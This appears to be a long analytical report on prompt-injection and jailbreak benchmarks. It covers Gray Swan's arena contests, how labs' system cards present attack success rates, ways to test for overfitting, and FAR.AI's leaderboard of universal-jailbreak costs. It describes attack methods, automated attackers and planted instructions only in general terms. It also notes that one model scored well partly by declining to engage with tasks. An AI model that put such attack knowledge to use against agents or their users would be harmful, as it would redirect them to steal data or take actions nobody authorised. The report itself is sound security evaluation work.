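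If harmful actions alone had counted, Gemini's rate would have been about eight times Opus's instead of seventeen times. The rule favours models that tell the user about their harmful actions. This helps because a user who knows about a theft can respond to it, but the agent has still sent the files to a stranger. The gap is even smaller when measured by scenarios, as participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and Gemini in all 37.

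The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity, so their habits could have favoured one model over another, but the researchers found no sign that weaker models had drawn more attackers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 joined only for the second wave, after participants had had time to practise, so the attack success rate against it may be too high.

Gray Swan turned off thinking, the step-by-step reasoning a model does before it answers, on most of the models. This may have made some of them look weaker than the versions people use. When the researchers later replayed successful attacks against Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, 35 per cent worked without thinking and 30 per cent with it.

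But thinking can also make a model easier to attack. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results for the older Opus 4.8 with and without thinking. Thinking cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 17.4 to 7.0 per cent in coding tasks, where the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario, but raised it from 17.8 to 31.5 per cent in browsing tasks, where the attacker had ten. We therefore can't tell from the published results which labs gained from the contest's setting.

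### The labs' part in the contest

Gray Swan ran the contest, built the benchmark and wrote the paper, but Anthropic proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design. Meta helped develop the scenarios and advised on running SecAlign, its model trained to resist prompt injection. OpenAI commented on the paper, and staff of all three companies are co-authors. The British and American government institutes commented on the scoring and scenarios. Google and Amazon aren't on the list of contributors, and their models were among the easier ones to break.

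A lab that proposes a contest can choose a subject it expects to do well in. Anthropic had reason to be confident because its models had taken the top three places in Gray Swan's spring contest. Lab employees who help write scenarios may also draw on the same ideas their colleagues use in safety training, which would unintentionally make the test easier for their own company's models.

Meta's result is evidence against simple favouritism. Meta had more documented influence over the scenarios than any other lab, yet its SecAlign model did much worse than the Claude and GPT models. There is also no evidence that Anthropic asked for the concealment rule that helped Opus.

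Gray Swan also asked vendors to turn off any filters they put on their models by default. The results therefore compare the models' own resistance, which is useful to researchers but can badly misrepresent the products. In Anthropic's browsing tests with thinking on and no safeguards, 29.7 per cent of attack attempts on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded, compared with 0.93 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack on either model succeeded, yet a contest run without safeguards would put Sonnet far ahead.

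The rule favours labs that have trained the model itself over labs that have focused on filters. It also prevents one kind of selective submission, since a lab can't add a filter just for the contest.

After the contest, each partner lab received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while the British and American institutes received everything. In the spring contest, the co-sponsoring labs had received the full dataset, including attacks on their rivals. The new arrangement protects the benchmark better because it withholds much of the data from each lab. Partner labs still get material that outsiders lack, and a lab with a weak model gets more of it because attacks on its model succeeded more often.

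Dziemian writes that the labs receive the data "to train defenses", so a lab that trains on last year's attacks is doing what the organiser intended. The worry is that its models will learn to stop those attacks and few others.

### What would count as overfitting

A better score on last year's attacks is not enough to show overfitting. The evidence to look for is a gain on replayed attacks that exceeds the gain on new ones. For two versions of a lab's model, the gain can be defined as:

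gain = 1 − (attack success rate on the new version / attack success rate on the old version)

overfitting gap = gain on replayed attacks − gain on new attacks

Suppose 50 per cent of last year's attacks work on the old version of a model and 10 per cent work on the new one, a reduction of 80 per cent. In a fresh contest, attackers succeed in 5 per cent of attempts on the old version and 4 per cent on the new one, a reduction of only 20 per cent. The gap between the two reductions is 60 percentage points, so most of the apparent progress has not carried over to new attacks.

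The replayed attacks have to be run on the old version of the model too, because an attack that worked once may not work again. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed. Success rates were relatively high on the Claude and GPT models, but even there the researchers say only that at least half of the attacks worked again. Someone who assumed that every attack would still work on the old version could credit a lab with fixing attacks when it had changed nothing.

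Some gap is also likely without any overfitting. Participants revised their attacks until they beat a particular model, so a different model has an advantage against those attacks even if its developer has never seen them. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of overfitting, and a better test is whether the gap is larger than that of a model whose developer had no access to the data.

### What the replayed attacks show

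The researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them against the contest's 13 models and two others. The table shows the share of these attacks that worked against some of the models, with one try per attack.

| Model | Replayed attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53 per cent |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | 51 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45 per cent |
| Kimi K2, without thinking | 35 per cent |
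| Kimi K2, with thinking | 30 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 per cent |

Kimi K2 can't read images, so it faced only 2,449 of the attacks.

Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the contest. It failed against 16 per cent of the attacks, a large improvement on the 45 per cent for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, since 344 of the attacks were included because they had worked against it. But this can't explain the difference. Even if all 344 had worked again, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have failed against 37 per cent of the remaining attacks, compared with at most 18 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

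Google clearly improved something. It may have trained Gemini 3 Pro on the same kinds of attacks, or made the model better at distinguishing its user's instructions from a stranger's. Either change would make replayed attacks succeed less often, and there is no comparable result from people trying new attacks on both versions.

Across all models, attacks succeeded in 2.5 per cent of attempts in coding scenarios, 3.1 per cent when the agent operated a computer and 4.8 per cent when it called other tools. The researchers suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, looked more like the data labs use in safety training. If so, models are safer in situations that resemble their training, as we would expect from overfitting. But participants may also have found it harder to slip a plausible instruction into a real transcript than into an invented one. Testing models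 on realistic scenarios from a field that labs haven't trained on would help separate the two explanations.

The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. But of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and only 1 per cent worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One attack template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

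An attack that beats a strong model usually beats the weaker ones too. This suggests that the models differ in general strength. If every lab had merely learned to block the attacks it had seen, one might expect each model to have different weaknesses, depending on what its developer had missed. The pattern is not conclusive, because a lab that had collected more known attacks than anyone else and trained on them all would also rank first. Many of the attacks that beat Qwen may be old ones that Anthropic already knew about.

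### Fixed tests and people who try again

There is much better evidence that fixed tests make defences look stronger than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Automated attacks that adapted to each defence, run with a large computing budget, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who between them broke every scenario in a selected subset. An automated search broke 69 per cent of the same scenarios.

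SecAlign, one of the 12 defences, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on a fixed test, but an adaptive attack succeeded in 96 per cent of cases. Gray Swan's contest offers some independent support, since the researchers' replay set includes 217 attacks that beat the 70-billion-parameter version of SecAlign, compared with 44 that beat Opus.

Nasr and colleagues warn that small fixed datasets carry "a high risk of overfitting". Their results fit that warning, but they don't separate overfitting from the greater danger of an attacker who can keep trying, compared with a fixed list of attacks. Defences trained on examples of attacks collapsed, but so did defences that only added instructions to the model's prompt. If training on known attacks were the main problem, the defences without such training should have held up better, although their designers may still have adjusted them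 until they passed a public test.

Later studies found smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences. On one small model, the average success rate rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. However, the fixed-attack rate comes from 420 test cases and the adaptive rate from a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so part of the rise may be due to the choice of cases.

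*AutoDojo* (2026) gave its automated attacker only a few tries, with no feedback except whether each had succeeded. The attacker still succeeded more often than the fixed tests had against many defences that had looked strong. Defences held up best when the user's request said exactly what the agent should do, and much less well when the agent's choices depended on material an attacker could reach. A contest whose scenarios all contain precise instructions could therefore make every model look safer than it would be when users make vague requests.

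*PIArena* (2026) comes closer to testing for overfitting, because it compares defences across different benchmarks. A defence that worked well on one often failed on another. Because these tests are fixed, an adaptive attacker's extra tries can't explain the difference. But some benchmarks are harder than others, which could also explain the failures, so the best evidence would be two defences whose ranking reverses from one benchmark to the next.

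Developers have at least become more careful about what they claim. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a new defence, limits its claims to fixed attacks. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack program, but it found nothing it could improve on. They left this out of their results instead of advertising it as a success, because a failed attack run is not evidence of a strong defence.

### OpenAI's model against old and newer attacks

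The nearest thing to a real overfitting test involves OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and it requires combining results from two rival companies.

OpenAI's Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues write in *GPT-Red* (2026) that models trained on limited collections of attacks "can quickly overfit to the specific attack patterns" in them. To address this, they trained an AI attacker, GPT-Red, against a varied group of models that were learning to resist it, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. They report that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios in OpenAI's copy of the Arena, compared with 13 per cent for the human participants. A model can therefore look fairly secure after a human contest and still have many weaknesses that a more persistent attacker would find.

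GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack that OpenAI replayed from the Arena dataset. Wallace and colleagues describe these attacks as held out, meaning that the model wasn't trained on them. When GPT-Red made new attacks in the same scenarios, fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts succeeded.

Anthropic tested GPT-5.6 on newer attacks the same month. It used a later wave of Gray Swan's contest, from the first quarter of 2026, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable variant, succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 20.0 per cent chance of success, almost the same as the 20.8 per cent against the older GPT-5.5.

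A perfect score on last year's attacks and almost no progress on this year's could reflect overfitting, differences between the two tests, or both. OpenAI replayed attacks on tool-calling agents, while the newer set also covers coding and operating a computer. Gray Swan and its partners chose the newer attacks because they worked on many models, so this set was probably harder than average. OpenAI's set may also have been easier than the full contest. Under the data-sharing rules, OpenAI would have received attacks on its own models and open-weight models, but not the attacks that had beaten Claude, which transferred best. It is unclear whether OpenAI had any attacks beyond those it was entitled to receive.

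Wallace and colleagues report GPT-5.6's score on the old human attacks but not GPT-5.5's, which is the most important missing number. If GPT-5.5 already resisted 99 per cent of those attacks, GPT-5.6 barely improved on either set, and there would be no overfitting gap to explain.

There is better evidence that GPT-5.6 adapted to GPT-Red, the attacker it was trained against. GPT-Red reliably broke OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5 but rarely broke GPT-5.6, while the human attacks in Anthropic's test worked about as often on GPT-5.6 as on GPT-5.5. OpenAI also reported that the success rate of one class of direct attack, discovered by an early version of GPT-Red, fell from about 95 per cent on GPT-5.1 to below 10 per cent on GPT-5.6. Training clearly worked against attacks in GPT-Red's style, but it seems to have helped much less against people who were attacking other models.

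Some of the training carried over to new tasks. OpenAI excluded whole groups of tasks from training, including all agentic coding, and GPT-5.6 resisted between 50 and 89 per cent of attacks on them. That is real progress, because the attacks were meant to be difficult. But GPT-Red seems to have generated these attacks too, so they are a better test of resistance in new situations than of resistance to a new attacker.

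Anthropic's figures for its own models show a milder version of the same pattern. The table uses the Claude models' results with thinking on and without safeguards. For GPT, Anthropic used the public service, which may include safeguards.

| Models compared | Test | What the rate counts | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | Gray Swan's early 2026 wave | Success within 15 attempts | 5.5 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 64 per cent |
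| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | Coding, with Gray Swan's automated attacker | Each of 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03 per cent | 0.56 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | Browsing, in Anthropic's own environments | Each of 10 attempts per scenario | 31.5 per cent | 3.70 per cent | 88 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's early 2026 wave | Success within 15 attempts | 20.8 per cent | 20.0 per cent | 4 per cent |

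Opus 5 improved on every test, but more on Anthropic's own coding and browsing tests than on the contest's attacks. The difference could be mild overfitting, since a lab works hardest on the weaknesses it finds in its own tests. It could also come from the way the tests work. In the coding test, the automated attacker had practised on earlier models, which gives any newer model an advantage.

The early 2026 attacks may not have been new to Anthropic either. It helped build the benchmark and must have had the 1,130 attacks to run them. An outsider can't tell from the scores whether those attacks, or similar ones, influenced Opus 5's training. The same doubt applies to OpenAI if it received that wave's attacks on its own models.

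### How fresh attacks could settle it

Nobody has yet shown that a lab overfitted to the Arena. Published evidence does show that fixed tests overstate security and that labs can improve far more against one set of attacks than against another. Training on known attacks could plausibly explain this uneven progress, but so could differences in how hard the tests are.

Gray Swan could test whether labs overfit to known attacks in its next wave. It would enter each lab's current model and the previous version under code names, and have people attack both during the same weeks. It would also replay an older wave's attacks on both versions. Because the participants, scenarios and settings would be the same for each pair, a larger improvement on the replayed attacks than on the new ones would be much stronger evidence of overfitting. The labs would have to keep the older versions running and unchanged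 until the contest ended.

The organisers could also split each wave's successful attacks at random, give the labs one half to train on and withhold the other. The attacks that labs receive now depend on which model each attack beat, so they differ in kind from the withheld ones. With a random split, the two halves would be equally old and difficult, so a model that resisted the shared half better would have learned those particular attacks. If 10 per cent of the shared attacks and 15 per cent of the withheld ones worked, the organisers would need about 690 attacks in each half for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The contest produced enough successful attacks in total, but only about 60 against Claude Opus 4.5, so a test based on one model's attacks would work better for weak models than for strong ones.

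A random split would not reveal that a lab had overfit to the contest's general style, because both halves share it. Only a new wave of attacks would, and those attacks would have to vary in goal as well as wording. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) points out that an evaluation can try many instructions aimed at a few harmful outcomes and leave other outcomes untested. For example, an agent that has learned never to send a password to a stranger may still follow an injected instruction to change a figure in the report its user asked for.

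The organisers would also need to check that the newer model still does its job. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that much of Fable 5's apparent advantage against one type of adaptive attack came from declining to engage. Resistance to attack also rose for some kinds of harm and fell for others, and a single average could hide both effects.

Organisers also need to choose carefully which attacks to replay. Anthropic warned that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the early 2026 set wasn't directly comparable with the others, because participants had developed attacks against that model during the contest. Organisers could avoid this problem by excluding attacks developed against a model from that model's score.

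Gray Swan sells services to the labs, so some readers would trust the answer more if it came from another organization. The British and American institutes have the full dataset from the 2025 contest, and CAISI plans to use it to improve its security measurements. Either institute could replay the withheld attacks on each new release without asking a lab for its data. To complete the test, it would still need people to devise new attacks on both the old and new versions, but the 2025 contest attracted 464 participants with a prize fund of only $40,000.

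## Attack scores in system cards: labs publish their rivals' results

Labs also use the attacks from these contests to advertise. On 24 November 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 with a chart comparing it with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and called the new model "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model". Google had released Gemini 3 within the previous week, and *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) described Anthropic's launch as an attempt to win back the title of best coding model.

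The attacks came from ART, the benchmark Gray Swan built from its spring 2025 contest. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), Gray Swan ran the test itself and used attacks that had already worked on several models.

### The same test at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

The chart, which Willison reproduced, gives three rates for each model. Each rate is the chance that at least one attack succeeds within the stated number of attempts.

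| Model, with thinking on | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 per cent | 33.6 per cent | 63.0 per cent |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6 per cent | 58.2 per cent | 87.8 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 per cent | 60.7 per cent | 92.0 per cent |

An attacker is 2.7 times as likely to beat GPT-5.1 as Opus 4.5 with one attempt, but only 1.4 times as likely with 100. The one-attempt figures therefore make Anthropic look better, while the 100-attempt figures give more support to the view that every model is unsafe. The 100-attempt figures can also favour Anthropic if they are presented as how often each model withstood every attempt. Opus 4.5 did so 37 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 8 per cent for Gemini, so by that measure it was three to five times as good. The order of GPT-5.1 and Gemini also depends on the number of attempts, since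 Gemini is ahead by a meaningless 0.1 points at one attempt and behind by 4.2 at 100.

The rates also rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success. At 4.7 per cent per attempt, the rate for Opus 4.5, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 63 per cent, which suggests that some scenarios were easy to break and others very hard. The average therefore understates the risk for a company whose agent does one of the easily broken jobs.

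Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing all three columns, because a chart of single attempts would have made its model look much safer. It also wrote that the results were meant to show progress, "not to claim the problem is solved". Willison pointed out that one attempt in 20 still worked and that ten attempts raised the chance of success to one in three. He concluded that developers should still assume that a motivated attacker will find a way through. In the headline of *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, The Decoder added that the model "still falls to strong attacks alarmingly often".

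### Opus 5 and the new benchmark

Anthropic had stopped reporting ART by the time it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases, so Anthropic argued that the benchmark no longer distinguished them from one another or from their competitors. It switched to Gray Swan's newer benchmark, built from the early 2026 wave of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and reported the chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts.

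| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0 per cent |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9 per cent |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9 per cent |

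The highest attack score listed for Anthropic's best model fell from 63.0 to 2.0 per cent in eight months. Some of that drop is real progress, but the attacks also changed, and the maximum number of attempts fell from 100 to 15. There is an innocent reason for the lower limit, since the new benchmark has 1,130 attacks for 28 scenarios, or about 40 per scenario, which is too few for 100 different attempts at each one.

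Anthropic also compared the models at different numbers of attempts, noting that one attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1 per cent) than 15 attempts on Opus 5. The comparison is accurate and very persuasive, but Anthropic could not have made a similar one in 2025, when ten attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded far more often than one attempt on either rival.

With only 28 scenarios, the small differences in the table are unreliable. If the rates are averages over scenarios, a model would score 2.0 per cent if attackers broke one scenario about half the time and never broke the other 27. One more weak scenario could put Opus 5 behind Mythos 5. The gap between Opus 5 and Sol is much harder to attribute to chance, because it is equivalent to about five scenarios that attackers break every time.

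### How fair was the comparison?

Anthropic's choice of settings did not favour its own models. It tested Claude without safeguards, while its rivals' public services may have had theirs on. If they did, the table understates how much more resistant Claude is than its rivals' models when all are compared without safeguards. In its account of the 2025 test, Anthropic doesn't specify whether any lab's safeguards were on.

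Anthropic helped design the newer benchmark, which is not ideal because it also won. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind as partners in building the arena, so at least two of the losing labs had a chance to object to the rules. The attacks in the 2025 chart came from a contest that all three labs sponsored and received data from. Unequal access to data is therefore a poor explanation for Claude's lead there, although the labs may have used the data differently.

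The choice of test is a better reason for suspicion. Anthropic published rivals' scores only on Gray Swan's benchmarks, and its own tests of coding, computer use and browsing cover only Claude models. Mythos 5 did badly in the browsing test without safeguards, and its June 2026 card doesn't show whether a GPT or Gemini model would have done better. But a comparison on a test Anthropic had built alone would have been easier to dismiss. The card's summary shows a similar preference. In it, Anthropic called the model "broadly comparable" to two earlier ones on agent security, then singled out its record result on Gray Swan's benchmark.

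OpenAI has since published its own results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released on 3 September. They cover a larger set of 1,810 attacks from the same arena, including some from April. GPT-5.6 Sol failed within 15 attempts 27.0 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in Anthropic's table. The two sets of attacks differ, so one figure cannot be used to correct the other. But OpenAI's result for its own model was worse than the one Anthropic had published, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic treated Sol unfairly.

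The two companies' tests rank OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. In Anthropic's table, Sol is the most resistant and Luna the least. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, its automated attacker, the average attack success rates were 3.77 per cent for Sol, 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). These rates are within a point of one another, so their order may mean little, but they show no gap like the one between 20.0 and 43.9 per cent in Anthropic's table.

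An automated attacker can also skew comparisons between models if it was trained against one lab's models. Before releasing Beam in November 2026, Reflection AI commissioned Gray Swan to attack it with Shade, an automated attacker that Anthropic also uses. Shade planted instructions in 85 recorded agent tasks. Reflection warned that Gray Swan had trained this attacker against Claude models, and that readers should treat comparisons between models with caution. That training would tend to make Shade more effective against Claude, so other models would look safer by comparison. Reflection deserves more credit for printing the warning because this bias would favour its own model.

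### One model at 96 per cent and at 27

OpenAI's September card contains a starker example of how presentation changes a score. For its internal tests, OpenAI reports the share of attempts that each model resisted, which for indirect attacks was 96.23 per cent for Sol and 99.79 per cent for the new model, GPT-6 Astra. A few paragraphs later, the card gives the Gray Swan results, in which attackers beat Sol 27.0 per cent of the time and Astra 8.5 per cent.

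The two results for Sol may be consistent. If each attempt has an independent 3.77 per cent chance of success, an attacker who gets 15 tries will succeed at least once about 44 per cent of the time, which is more than Gray Swan found. But customers will get very different ideas of the model from a salesperson who says it "resists 96 per cent of attacks" and one who says it "falls to more than a quarter of attackers".

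Scores are also hard to compare from one year's card to the next. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Shade succeeded against Opus 4.5 with thinking in 10 per cent of coding scenarios when given 200 attempts at each. In July 2026 the equivalent result for Opus 5 was 13 scenarios out of 40, or 32.5 per cent. The increase doesn't show that Claude got worse, because Gray Swan keeps improving Shade. This is one legitimate reason to include rivals in a chart, since a lab's score means more when readers can compare it with a competitor's score against the same attacks.

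### What readers saw

The July table reached many people who never opened the card. The security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted Anthropic's paragraph of results for Claude, Muse Spark and the GPT models in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). He left out the paragraph before it, in which Anthropic explains that it helped build the benchmark and tested its rivals under different conditions. He commented that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, but that defenders are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

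Boris Cherny of Anthropic also promoted the result, saying he found it more exciting than the model's other scores and "a bit buried in the system card" (Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* put the most favourable reading in its headline, then explained that the attack success rate of zero in 129 browsing scenarios depended on extra safeguards.

Publishing detailed results can also backfire. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time with thinking on and no safeguards. VentureBeat ran a heading about Anthropic's browser agent getting hijacked, although the rate fell to 0.5 per cent with safeguards on. OpenAI had published less about GPT-5.5 the month before, which gave headline writers less material. VentureBeat criticised OpenAI for testing "one surface, with attacks it already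 knew", but a complaint about methods hurts a company less than a headline about its product being hijacked.

### What each lab has published

VentureBeat overstated the difference between labs when it compared the cards for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 and presented prompt injection as a metric for which only one developer publishes numbers. OpenAI's earlier cards had included injection tests, including one on connectors, which link a model to outside services. OpenAI dropped those tests in September because its recent models had nearly mastered them, so the more specific criticism of GPT-5.5 is better supported.

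| Lab | What it published | Where readers can compare it with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Attack success rates for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, some with and without safeguards | Its own system cards and the paper on Gray Swan's late 2025 contest |
| OpenAI | Scores on known attacks (April 2026), rates against GPT-Red (August) and Gray Swan's benchmark within 15 attempts (September) | Anthropic's cards and the contest paper |
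| Google | Four outside testers of Gemini 3, in VentureBeat's comparison | Anthropic's cards and the contest paper |
| Meta | Results for its SecAlign model, in the contest paper its staff helped write | Anthropic's cards and the contest paper |

The last column shows how much of the public comparison comes from one company. A buyer comparing Muse Spark with GPT-5.6 on injection can find both scores in a document that neither Meta nor OpenAI wrote.

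### Did the pressure spread?

According to the economists' argument about silence, once the best lab discloses its score, the next best will follow. Anthropic's charts don't quite fit this pattern because they included its rivals' scores along with its own. Meta could not hide Muse Spark's 16.5 per cent by staying silent. A lab in that position has less reason to reveal an old score and more reason to wait for a better one.

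OpenAI has behaved roughly as this would predict. It did not adopt Gray Swan's benchmark in the months after the November 2025 chart, and in April 2026 it was still reporting scores against known attacks. In December 2025, according to The Decoder, it conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Presenting prompt injection as an industry-wide problem suited a company whose model had just scored worse than a competitor's. The warning is also probably true, and Anthropic had included a milder version of it with the chart, in which its own model did best.

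On 3 August 2026, ten days after the Opus 5 card came out, OpenAI added injection results to the GPT-5.6 card. Anthropic's table may at most have hurried the update, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red well before the Opus 5 card appeared. The new figures are not directly comparable with those in Anthropic's table, since they came from OpenAI's own environments and counted single attempts.

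The September card is better evidence that the practice spread. OpenAI used Gray Swan's benchmark and reported results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts, exactly as Anthropic had done. It also had good news to report, because Astra's attack success rate was more than two-thirds lower than Sol's. In the text, OpenAI compares Astra only with Sol, which was probably wise, because a crude comparison suggests that Opus 5 would still have been ahead. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on the smaller set of attacks, while Astra's, tested with safeguards on, was about a third of Sol's on the larger set.

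Reflection's report followed in November, and its description of the arena's scenarios repeats whole sentences from Anthropic's July card. Either Reflection copied its competitor or Gray Swan supplied the text to both companies. The second possibility suggests a more ordinary explanation for the whole trend. If several labs buy the same testing from Gray Swan, their cards will look alike whether or not a rival embarrassed them.

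Customers may have mattered more than either. By 2026 these companies were selling agents that read email, browse the web and handle files, and a business that gives an agent access to its accounts will want to know how easily a stranger can redirect it. TechRepublic ended its article on the GPT-5.6 figures with advice for such businesses on permissions and human approval. Customer demand would explain why several labs, including those that no rival had named, began to publish more at about the same time. Regulation could also have encouraged them to publish, but a general duty to report safety tests does not readily explain why two companies chose the same benchmark and the same limit of 15 attempts.

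No lab has said that a competitor's chart made it publish. The evidence is consistent with such charts having a modest effect on how and when labs disclose, and with better models and more nervous customers having more influence on whether they disclose at all.

### Publishing a comparison you lose

The leader gains most from a comparison, so a chart that a lab wins is weak evidence that it believes in disclosure. *Beam Model Technical Report* offers much stronger evidence because it includes a chart that its own lab, Reflection, loses. Reflection ran Beam and ten other open-weight models through two injection tests in its own agent software, planting one fixed message written to look as if it came from the user.

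| Model | First test, 949 attacks | Second test, 560 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0 per cent | 0.0 per cent |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1 per cent | 0.0 per cent |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.9 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| Beam | 3.1 per cent | 3.6 per cent |

Five rivals beat Beam on both injection tests, and Reflection acknowledges that its model's rates were low "but not the lowest". The same five did better than Beam when a simulated user spent up to 15 turns trying to persuade each model to take harmful actions. The other five models did worse than Beam on at least one injection test, and attacks on the weakest succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time on both.

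Reflection had less to lose from publishing this result than OpenAI or Google would have. Anyone can download Beam and repeat the test, so hiding the result would have gained Reflection little. It could also report that a short instruction to ignore commands found in outside material cut Beam's rates to 0.3 and 0.0 per cent. Reflection advertised Beam's high rate of refusing harmful requests, on which Beam beats the models it is compared with, in the report's opening summary and put the injection results more than a hundred pages later. Still, it could have tested Beam alone, or left out the Chinese models that beat it.

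OpenAI and Meta have also helped publish a comparison they lost, though less directly. Their employees co-wrote the paper on Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, in which Claude Opus 4.5 came first. A lab that joins such a paper agrees to publication before it knows the result, or at least cannot easily back out once it knows, so it is more firmly committed than when it writes a system card alone.

Anthropic has published unflattering comparisons between its own models. The July card shows Sonnet 5 resisting browser attacks better than the more expensive Opus 5 when safeguards are off. Anthropic has had little occasion to publish a loss to another company, because Claude models led the Gray Swan comparisons it printed. That may be changing, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest attack success rate in Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026. If Anthropic prints that result in its next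 system card, it will be better evidence of a commitment to disclosure than any comparison that Claude models led.

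## Rankings that labs do not control

A lab decides which tests go into its own system card, but it doesn't control the tests behind the AI Security Leaderboard, which the non-profit FAR.AI launched on 29 July 2026. FAR.AI attacked four companies' leading models through the interface that software developers use, and ranked them by how much an attacker would have to spend to break each one.

### What it costs to break a model

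FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests of a given kind and can therefore be reused. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to give usable help with at least 75 per cent of 72 requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber attacks.

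The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per area. Only attacks that succeeded on at least half were tried on 24 more, and only those that did so again on those were tried on the full set.

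The headline cost is the amount FAR.AI spent on random attacks against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Grok comes from SpaceXAI, into which Elon Musk merged xAI.

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
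| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

FAR.AI announced that the cost of breaking the models varied by "over a hundredfold". The claim holds for Grok, which was at least 240 times cheaper to break than the top two models, but the known gap for Gemini is about fiftyfold.

FAR.AI's $14,000 figure for Claude and GPT is a statistical lower limit on the cost of breaking them, not the cost of an attack that succeeded. If a share p of all random attacks worked, the chance of 1,000 in a row failing would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 0.3 per cent. FAR.AI can therefore be 95 per cent confident that an attacker would need more than 330 random attacks on average, compared with 16 for Grok and 56 for Gemini. The limit is the same for Claude and GPT, so it can't show which is stronger.

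The gap between Grok and the top two is at least 21-fold when measured in attacks, far less than the 240-fold gap in cost. The rest presumably reflects the cost of testing each attack, which depends partly on what the developer charges. A cheap model will therefore look less secure than an equally secure expensive one. The number of attacks would have been a better measure, although no lab is likely to raise its prices to climb a safety ranking.

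The average is also a poor estimate of what one attacker would pay, because many of the successful attacks were near-copies of one another. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of finding one jailbreak and confirming that it works reliably.

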